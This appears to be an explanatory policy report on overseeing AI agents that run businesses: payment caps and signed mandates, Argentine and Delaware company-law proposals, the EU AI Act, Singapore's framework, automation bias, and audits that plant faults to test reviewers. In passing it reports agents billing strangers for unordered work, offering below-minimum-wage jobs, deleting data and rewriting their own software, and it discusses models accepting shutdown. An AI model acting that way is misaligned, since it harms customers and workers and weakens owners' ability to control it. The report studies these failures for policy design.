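By default, Meow's agents cannot move money on their own. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026), Arvanaghi, Meow's chief executive, explains that the owner decides whether to allow each type of transfer and sets limits per payment and per day. The owner completes sensitive actions through a secure link outside the chat, and the agent's actions are recorded in the same audit log as a person's.

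A firm needs both a per-payment cap and a daily cap. With a limit of $500 per payment and no daily limit, an agent that made one mistaken $500 payment a minute would lose $30,000 in an hour. With a daily cap of $1,000, the same loss would take 30 days, so even an owner who rarely checks the account would have time to notice the payments on a bank statement.

A list of permitted payees blocks a different fault, payment to a stranger. For example, it would stop an agent from paying a forged invoice from a new supplier. But it does little if a permitted payee is a large online marketplace, where the agent can buy almost anything.

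The remaining control is a second approval for payments above a threshold. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* notes that a busy online shop can choose higher thresholds and fewer approvals, while a cautious professional firm can require a person to approve any meaningful sum. This is convenient, but the business with the most payments may check the smallest share of them. An agent can also stay below a threshold unintentionally, by splitting a $900 order into three deliveries of $300. The software should add up payments to the same supplier over several days before comparing the total with the limit.

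Amazon's payment service for agents does not let the agent change such limits. A person sets up the wallet and the spending limit through a separate administrative route, and the agent can spend only within that limit, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*.

These limits apply only to outgoing payments. Meow's agents can also send invoices, and the controls Meow describes would not have stopped the invoices that the Bottleneck Labs agent sent to strangers.

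### One purchase with a signed mandate

A payment within the cap may still be one the owner didn't want. The software company SAS expects a surge in payment disputes over purchases by agents, such as a $900 toaster that nobody approved, according to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*. Signed mandates are meant to settle such disputes. A mandate is a digital document that authorises an agent to buy something, signed by a person with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one word of the document has changed.

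Google published a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Suppose the owner of an online shop that sells mugs tells her agent to buy 500 boxes that fit them, from either of two suppliers, for at most $300, by Friday. In the original version of AP2, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent restates the request in its own words and puts it into an Intent Mandate, with the permitted suppliers and an expiry date. The owner reads this on her phone and signs it.
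2. Overnight, while she is asleep, one supplier drops its price to $280. The supplier's software sends the agent a cart listing the boxes, the price and the delivery terms, and signs it, which commits the supplier to those terms.
3. The agent accepts on the strength of the Intent Mandate. If the owner had been present, she would have seen the finished cart and signed that as well.
4. A Payment Mandate tells the card network and the owner's bank that an agent was involved and whether the owner was present, so the bank can refuse the payment or ask her about it.

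The boxes arrive on Thursday and are too small for the mugs. The owner complains to her bank, which asks for the record. It shows that the request was signed with her key, that the supplier was on her list, that the price was under $300, and that nobody altered the documents afterwards. If the supplier had charged $380 or the agent had bought from a third firm, the same record would have proved her right within minutes. This is a large improvement on an ordinary card payment, which shows the bank the amount and the merchant but not the customer's instructions.

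But the Intent Mandate was for "500 small cardboard boxes". The agent had left out the mugs when it restated her request, and she signed without noticing. Her original words are in the chat, which she did not sign. The supplier delivered what the documents describe, so she will probably have to pay for the boxes, or at least for returning them.

The signature proves only that someone with access to her key approved the agent's wording, not that she read it or understood what was missing. If the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study had needed to sign for it, all their signatures would have been valid, and nobody could have told from them which testers had considered the command carefully.

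A better form could help a little. The owner could type the size and maximum price herself instead of confirming a summary, and the software could show her original request next to the agent's version. Both would slow her down, which is tolerable for a $300 order but probably not for a $3 one. She could also sign fewer, broader mandates, but these would specify less about each purchase.

Mandates also depend on the signing key belonging to a person and the agent being unable to use it. An owner's phone that requires a fingerprint before signing meets that condition fairly well. In a company set up as ClawBank describes Manfred's, the agent might hold the key itself. Its mandates would then show that the agent had authorised its own purchase, and a supplier with an unpaid bill would still have to find out whose name the bank has on file.

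## Companies without human managers in law: the Argentine bill and the Delaware proposal

Under current law, an AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own money or owe debts, so its acts count as those of the person or company that uses it. In 2026, Argentina's government and Delaware's secretary of state each proposed a kind of company that AI agents could run from day to day. Under both proposals, the company would be the legal person, not the agent, but it is harder to determine who would pay the company's debts if it could not.

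### How the law treats an agent's acts

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. If a human agent cheats a customer, the customer can sue both the agent and the employer. Courts generally treat software as a tool, and it cannot be sued. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or reviewed the terms. An owner therefore usually has to pay for 500 boxes that her software agent ordered while she was asleep.

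After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and Air Canada refused the refund. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That argument would have left Moffatt with a claim against a chatbot that owned nothing. The tribunal rejected it, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts.

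California has since barred a similar argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the fault. The parties could also dispute who "used" the agent. A parent company might argue that only its subsidiary did, and the subsidiary may have no money.

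### A company that nobody owns

Attribution works as long as there is somebody to attribute the act to. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that US company law already allows a company with no human behind it. The method uses an LLC, whose owners are called members:

1. A person registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
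3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue if it has no members.
4. The person withdraws. The company still has legal personality, and the program makes its decisions.

The third step is contested. Many states base their LLC laws on a model law under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because the model law does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. If a state required an LLC to have a member, the founder could set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both.

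Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the argument seriously and warned in 2018 that criminals would have the most use for such companies, since nobody can imprison a program and its makers could stay out of sight. He also doubted that lawmakers would stop these companies from forming, because states and countries compete for registration fees and the companies would need only one place willing to register them.

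Other scholars doubted that the method would work. Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not read statutes written for human businesses to give software a company of its own. Bayern replied that judges apply the text of these statutes, which give members great freedom, and that discomfort with the result is not a legal reason to refuse it. John Nay, who later helped write the Delaware proposal, largely sided with Bayern in a 2023 essay in *Science*. He now says its argument was that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge.

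The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because US banks still ask for the name of a human who controls the company, as they would have in Manfred's case. Even without clever legal drafting, an owner who stops paying attention leaves a company almost as unsupervised.

### What the Argentine bill contains

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 to replace the 1972 companies law. The current law does not allow for a company without people, El Cronista explains. Partners must be humans or companies with human representatives, and directors are responsible for fraud or bankruptcy. A lawyer at the advisory firm BDO expected the new law to be the first of its kind in the world, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (2026).

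Article 14 of the Argentine government's bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), covers companies of any type that do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and need no employees or other human staff for their ordinary operations. This wording is more cautious than Milei's term, "non-human" companies. Such a company must state in its statutes that it operates this way and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its agents cause.

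An AI agent could not own such a company under the Argentine bill, because partners must be human or legal persons. The founding document must identify each partner. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that human shareholders would be allowed but not required, which is true only in the sense that another company can hold the shares. The bill expressly lets single-member companies own other single-member companies, so a customer might have to trace several layers of ownership to find a human. It also prohibits hidden partners and people who lend their names, and makes both liable without limit. This liability could be a powerful deterrent if someone can prove who these people are.

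The rules on human representatives vary with the type of company. In a simplified joint-stock company, a flexible form that the registry must record within 24 hours, one or more humans "may" act as legal representatives. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules run as software and whose members usually hold digital tokens, must have at least one human representative. These representatives are liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers, or breaches of the law, the company's statutes or their instructions. A representative who signs what the registry needs but never checks on the business could be hard to hold liable, unless the neglect broke a law.

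Under the bill's general rules, partners choose the amount of capital freely and, unless the statutes set another figure, pay in a quarter of any cash contribution at the start. Article 14 does not require automated companies to hold extra capital, carry insurance or keep a log of their agents' decisions. Low capital requirements are not unusual; Vanney (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence within Corporate Structures*, notes that Spain requires one euro and the Netherlands one cent. But the bill also keeps financial information out of a company's public file. A customer could look up the company's owners free of charge, but could not check there whether it could pay for damage it caused.

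### Growth, limited liability and impunity

The government's case is partly about tax. The minister of deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, predicts that AI agents will produce 90% of GDP within ten years. El Cronista reports that he imagines 50 million Argentines alongside 500 million agents that produce for the whole world and pay taxes in Argentina. A former deputy, Alejandro Rodríguez, replied that this could multiply the country's output by six without creating a single job.

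Milei argued in the *Financial Times* in June that few people would run AI systems without limited liability, which protects owners from their company's debts. An AI system that exercises its own judgement in unpredictable surroundings may do things its owner never expected, and without that protection, he argues, the owner could lose their house. He compares the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cites a 2023 ruling in which a federal court in California found that a DAO called bZx could count as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts.

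That ruling is a good reason to give DAOs a proper legal form, but an AI-run shop can already get one by registering as an ordinary company. A textbook passage quoted by Vanney also points to a weakness in the wider argument. Owners with unlimited liability prefer to help run the business to control their risk, whereas limited liability lets them invest in many firms without helping to run any. If a factory's owner is absent, its managers and workers might still notice a fault, but an automated company may have nobody else who could.

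Article 3 of the bill allows a court to disregard the company and make its partners or controllers pay if they used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The victim does not have to prove fraudulent intent. However, courts must apply the article narrowly and case by case, so it helps mainly victims who can afford a lawsuit. Even so, an engineer writing on X went too far in calling the plan "programmed impunity: human gains, social harm and responsibility shifted onto machines". The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a broader objection, that legal status would give non-human agents access to the financial, economic and political systems.

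Senators raised similar doubts when Sturzenegger appeared before them in June, including concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and employment (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The minister answered that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). However, the behavior of agents that have run businesses so far gives some reason to think they would be. One agent sent strangers invoices for work they had not ordered, and another offered a job below the minimum wage.

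### The retreat in August

The bill stalled after the June hearing. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the governing party revived it in committee on August 11. On August 19 the party gave way on the main point. Companies that use AI would now have to have a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that on August 20 the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee, with weeks of debate to come.

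Whether the law would require a responsible human depends on its wording. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, spoke of "physical" persons, meaning humans, being responsible. But she also said that the managing body should include at least one *legal* person with the skill to control the automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. If a company meets the requirement, an owner could appoint one with no money, perhaps one that also runs on agents. The register would then list a responsible company, but the law would not guarantee that a human reads complaints.

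A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability. Each company would need a human living in Argentina who answers for the lawful operation of the system and for duties to customers, workers and the tax office. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would have to buy liability insurance, and all would have to keep records from which an authority could reconstruct important automated decisions.

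Its most inventive rule suspends limited liability if the responsible human leaves and the company appoints no replacement within 30 days. The managers, and any partners who tolerated the vacancy, then personally owe the debts that arise while the post is empty. This gives owners a financial reason to keep the post filled. The rule would do less about a person who keeps the title but stops answering messages, as Tally's owner did.

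### The Delaware proposal

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters far beyond the state. In July 2026 Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, proposed the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Norm Ai builds AI for legal and compliance work and leads the partnership designing the rules, so it may profit from the companies it is helping to regulate.

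*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the AIC as a company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. Like other companies, the AIC would be a legal person. It would have exactly one member, a person or another entity, who must keep it adequately capitalised. The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless they failed in that duty or used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The AIC would also have to keep a log of its activities.

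AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. A committee would decide which companies to admit. Its members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of the state supreme court, the chair of the state's AI commission, and outside lawyers and technologists. AICs could not engage in banking. The programme would end after 30 months, when legislators could decide on permanent rules.

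Each AIC would have to tell the businesses and customers it deals with that it is an authorised test entity, that the state does not endorse it, when the test ends, and how to complain. The complaint information is the most useful, because customers could reach officials who can suspend the company, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it. A customer of an ordinary online shop may have only the shop's own chatbot to complain to.

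People would therefore admit the company, fund it and, if necessary, stop it. The published outline does not require a named human to watch the agent while it trades. The committee could make this a condition of entry, and it might supervise a small number of companies well. Supervision would be much harder if the legislature later opened this type of company to everyone, because a committee that includes a chief justice can review very little.

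Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would only drive the activity offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Some operators would surely leave, but people who want to avoid courts have little reason to join a sandbox with logs, capital rules and a complaints office. The AIC would therefore mostly attract firms already willing to identify themselves. The trial could still produce useful evidence about how such firms fail.

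### One dangerous product under three sets of rules

Suppose an AI-run shop sells phone chargers that catch fire. It pays its $2 million profit to its only owner and has $5,000 left when 40 injured customers seek compensation. They have lost $30,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. The agent chose the charger because it was cheap and sold well, and nobody checked whether it was safe.

If the company is an ordinary LLC and its customers are in California, they can sue it under existing US law. They will probably win, since a shop is generally liable for defective goods even if it was not careless. If they share the $5,000 equally, each gets $125, less than half a cent on the dollar. They can also sue the manufacturer, if it is within reach of the courts.

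To recover more from the shop's side, the customers have to sue the owner. Most states allow creditors to undo payments that left a company with too little money for its line of business, usually within four years. The customers would argue that a seller of electrical goods needed far more than $5,000. If they succeed, the $2 million is enough to pay everyone in full. Limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own negligence, so the customers could also argue that the owner was careless in letting an agent choose chargers without a safety check. AB 316 would stop the owner from answering that the agent had acted by itself. Both arguments take time and lawyers, and the owner may have spent the money before the case is over.

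If Bayern's company without members had sold the chargers, the customers would have no owner to sue. They would have to find out where the $2 million went, perhaps to another company or a crypto wallet, and whether the founder still had any part in it.

Under the government's first draft of the Argentine bill, the company again owes the full amount and has $5,000. When a company goes into liquidation, partners must pay in any capital they promised but have not yet contributed. If the owner promised $10,000 and paid a quarter, the customers get another $7,500, for a total of $12,500, or about 1% of what they are owed. To recover the rest, they have to persuade a court to apply Article 3 against the owner. The responsible person promised in August would give them another possible defendant, but it is unclear from Bullrich's remarks how much that person would owe.

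In Delaware's sandbox, the customers would sue the AIC and then its member, who had a duty to keep it adequately capitalised. Taking out $2 million and leaving $5,000 looks like a clear breach, and the breach removes the member's protection. The customers would need a more complicated argument under the other two regimes. The log might also show that the agent had read complaints about smoke and kept selling.

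| Rules | Money available without a fight over limited liability | How customers could reach the $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US law | $5,000 | Undo the payments to the owner, or prove the owner's own negligence |
| Argentine bill, first draft | $5,000 plus any unpaid capital | Persuade a court to disregard the company |
| Delaware proposal | $5,000 plus any capital the state has made it set aside | Show that the member failed to capitalise the company |

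The Delaware customers do best, but only if the member has money. Since the member may be an entity, the owner could make an empty holding company the member and pass the $2 million through it. The customers would then win against the holding company and still have to pursue the human behind it. The committee could prevent this by requiring the AIC to keep a fixed sum in an account that neither the agent nor the member can touch. With $250,000 set aside, the customers would be sure of about 21 cents on the dollar, whoever the member was.

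### Compulsory insurance or a human director

Requiring companies to hold capital is easy to check, but it is an expensive way to prepare for a rare disaster. Suppose one shop in 100 causes $1.2 million of harm each year. To be sure of covering that harm, every shop would have to set aside $1.2 million, which almost none could afford. An insurer that covered all 100 would need an average of $12,000 a year from each, plus its costs and profit.

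An insurer also has its own reason to supervise. Before selling a policy, it can require safety certificates, spending limits and a working off switch, and it can charge careless businesses more. But insurers have little experience of losses caused by agents, so early policies may be expensive or exclude the harms that matter most. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and they lapse if nobody pays the premium. The rival Argentine bill exempts smaller businesses from its insurance rule, though they can also cause serious harm, for example by selling a charger that starts a house fire.

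A human director addresses a different problem, which is that someone has to receive the first complaint about smoke and be able to stop the sales. Courts can also disqualify directors or imprison them for fraud, which is one answer to El Cronista's question about who goes to jail when an AI commits fraud. Britain already requires every company to have at least one human director.

The requirement is easy to satisfy on paper. A 1998 review for the British government found that the 575 inhabitants of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 directorships, an average of 26 each, counting children. Directors for hire could serve AI-run companies too, unless the law limited how many companies one person could direct. Even a conscientious director would face the same review problem as in the invented firm, which makes 2,000 decisions a day. Directors are also not normally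 liable for their company's debts, so an honest director might have no duty to pay the 40 customers, and might have only $20,000 in savings.

Insurance helps people already burned by the charger more than a director would, but a director who can stop sales better protects people who have not yet bought it. The rival Argentine bill is the strongest of the three proposals because it would require both, at least for larger companies. The government's first draft required neither for automated companies as such. Delaware has the better rule on capital and could add a named human without changing much else.

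Several US states have instead declared that AI cannot be a legal person: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws would rule out a defence like the one Air Canada made to the tribunal, but they do not clearly prevent a company, which is already a legal person, from following an AI agent's decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers. Companies with AI managers might still do business with customers in Ohio, because a company formed in one state can usually operate in the others.

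## Rules that require a responsible person: the EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

The European Union's AI Act requires firms that use certain AI systems to put competent people in charge of each one, with the power to stop it. This duty doesn't cover most of what an AI-run shop does, and it applies to hiring only from December 2027. Singapore's 2026 framework covers almost everything such a shop does, but it is voluntary. Both rely on people to notice an AI system's mistakes, and experiments since the 1990s have found that people often miss them.

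### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it "in a safe state". Stopping a shop's agent safely takes some planning, because an agent that halts after charging a customer but before ordering the parcel has not reached a safe state.

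The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. The article does not require the firm to name its overseers publicly, and does not make them personally liable. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that firms often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

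A small shop can end up with both sets of duties. If its owner tells a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, the owner has given it a high-risk purpose, and the shop may then count as the provider under Article 25. For small firms, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, so a shop with sales of €500,000 could be fined at most €15,000.

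The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on July 27, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay by noting that technical standards and national authorities were both late.

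That is a fair reason for a delay, but it gives Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, whose agent recruits baristas and gives them instructions, another year before Article 26 could apply. A system already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An agent that rewrites its own software, like Skyfall's Steve, might lose that exemption without anyone at the firm noticing.

### Hiring a packer and pricing a mug

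Suppose an AI-run shop in Lyon sells mugs and needs a packer. Its agent advertises the job, rejects 115 of the 120 applicants and gives the owner a shortlist of the other five. Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates, but not setting the price of a mug.

The table also shows how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, treats each decision. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

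| Decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Does the GDPR restrict leaving it to software alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering job applications | Yes | Yes |
| Recommending a dismissal | Yes | Yes, if nobody really reviews it |
| Choosing who sees a job advert | Yes, if the agent targets it | Usually not |
| Checking a customer's credit for payment by instalments | Yes | Yes |
| Setting one price for everyone | No | No |
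| Setting a different price for each customer | Usually not | Only if the price effectively shuts someone out |
| Writing and placing product adverts | No | Usually not |
| Ordering stock | No | No |

Most of the harm described so far in AI-run businesses came from decisions in the lower half of the table. Article 26 would not have required an overseer for the Bottleneck Labs agent that billed strangers for work they had not ordered. Consumer and product-safety laws still apply to such conduct, but they mostly punish bad results and don't require a person to watch for them.

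Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

In Lyon, the owner interviews the five shortlisted candidates and chooses carefully among them, but software alone rejected the other 115. Reading all 115 applications at three minutes each would take five hours and 45 minutes, which is tolerable for a shop that hires once or twice a year.

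Signing the agent's list without reading it would not satisfy European regulators' guidance, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's ranking of applicants. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

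### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched its guidance for AI agents in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

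Singapore's current framework is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the government agency responsible for the digital economy. It acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so firms do most of the work before launch. A firm first decides which tools and data an agent may use. It should enforce those limits with access controls wherever it can, because instructions in a prompt are less reliable, as the PocketOS deletion illustrates.

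The software company Dayos, for example, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. An AI agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

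The sorting is sensible, but granting access is not always reversible. Dayos puts requests for access in its lowest tier because it can withdraw access later. If the agent lets the wrong person open a salary file, that person will still know the salaries after access is withdrawn.

IMDA also recommends dividing responsibility among leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It says a person should approve actions that are high-stakes, unusual or irreversible, and it counts payments and sent messages as irreversible. An online shop owner who took this literally would have to approve every email to a customer. The owner would have to decide which emails to review, and might approve each new type once and then let the agent send it.

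Another recommendation is that the software should refuse the action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable. This would have mattered in the case of Tally, the agent whose owner stopped replying on day 2. Under this rule, an owner's silence stops the risky part of the business, which gives the owner a reason to come back.

### Microsoft's draft code

Both sets of rules address what firms build around an AI model. Microsoft also proposes to change the models themselves. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft, *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026), to guide its model development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task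 rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Weak off switches, such as Tally's STOP file, would work better if the model reliably accepted shutdown. But a shop owner can't inspect a model's training, and a business still has to decide whose shutdown orders count, as it did when a staff member asked Vendo to terminate itself. The owner therefore still needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, whatever the model's developer promises.

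### How often overseers miss mistakes

Researchers have measured automation bias by giving people a helpful machine and then making it fail. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that watched the gauges and alerted them to problems. When the computer missed a problem, those students responded to it 59% of the time, while students without a computer responded 97% of the time. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

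Professionals make the same mistake. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

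Warning people about automation bias, as Article 14 proposes, does not seem to be enough either. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works.

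Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest version of this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things that, according to the research, people mostly can't do. He thinks such policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets its makers and users avoid blame. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

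Green writes about governments, which can jail people or stop their benefits. A mug shop has no voters to consult, but its owner could test before launch whether the overseer catches mistakes. Neither Article 26 of the EU AI Act nor Singapore's framework requires this.

### The overseer as a crumple zone

A nominal overseer with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

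The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this pattern. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also faulted Uber's safety culture. The company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. A driver watching the road could have braked, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually needs no help, and Uber had given that job to one person.

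A shop could create a similar position cheaply by paying a student to be its "AI overseer" for ten hours a week, with 2,000 decisions a day to check and no password for the payment account. If the agent then rejected every applicant over 50, the owner would have someone to blame. But the firm would be in breach of Article 26, because the student plainly lacks the authority and support it requires. The American rule for brokers avoids the problem differently. It makes a broker's chief executive certify the firm's trading controls, and a chief executive can pay for a missing control.

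### Fewer decisions and more time

This evidence seems to support Andon Labs, which calls human review a mirage. But most of the experiments tested people who had to judge one case after another with a machine's answer already in front of them, and oversight works better under other conditions.

In a follow-up experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice, for example by making them decide for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answer did, though people liked them less. The owner in Lyon could read and rank ten applications before opening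 the agent's list.

Selecting cases well can also save time. Lång and colleagues (2023) ran a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 80,000 women. In one group, software scored each mammogram, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The software group had 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 244 cancers in it, against 203 in the comparison group. The software also marked suspicious areas, so these results weren't due to selection alone. Radiologists have also done badly when given misleading suggestions.

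If a shop owner has half an hour a day to review decisions, I would have them spend ten minutes on each of three decisions rather than spread the time over ten. The three might be a dismissal, a new type of product and a change to the agent's own limits. Software has to enforce spending caps and similar rules on everything else, and someone has to find out later what the software missed.

### An audit that tests the reviewer

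That later check requires a complete log. For each action, the log should record what the agent did, the information it had, the rule that allowed the action, anyone who approved it, and the versions of the model and instructions. IMDA advises firms to make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's framework, also logs the actions that its payroll controls block, so an auditor can see what the agent tried to do.

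The EU's six-month minimum for keeping records is short for hiring. A rejected applicant in France has five years to sue for discrimination, and the shop might delete the only record of why its agent rejected them before they sue. But data-protection law bars firms from keeping personal data longer than necessary. A locked archive that only an auditor or a court can open would be a reasonable compromise.

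The auditor then draws a random sample, which the agent must not be able to predict. If the auditor recognises every fault and finds none in 600 decisions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 200 of all decisions are faulty. Checking the sample at three minutes per decision takes 30 hours. Even after this result, the invented firm that makes 2,000 decisions a day could still have almost ten faulty decisions a day.

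Adding known faults to the sample tests that assumption. Suppose the reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted faults and three real ones. The reviewer is catching about 60% of faults, so the sample probably contains about five real ones. With only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. This rough estimate is still more informative than the override rate, the share of an agent's actions that people reject or change. IMDA suggests tracking the override rate, but it is as easy to misread as Claude Code's approval rate.

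Planting faults may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports insert fake pictures of weapons into X-ray scans partly for this reason. A shop would have to make its fakes harmless, for instance by addressing a false invoice to the auditor, and hard enough to spot that catching them suggests careful review.

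An owner who both plants the faults and reviews the decisions will find every fault, so someone outside the firm should do one of the two jobs. New York City's experience with outside audits is discouraging. Since 2023 it has required employers to publish a yearly independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools. Students checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. But a rule that lets the owner decide whether an audit is necessary will produce few audits. An insurer or payment company could instead require an audit and insist that the auditor get records directly from the bank, the payment processor and the server.

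### When the written reasoning is no guide

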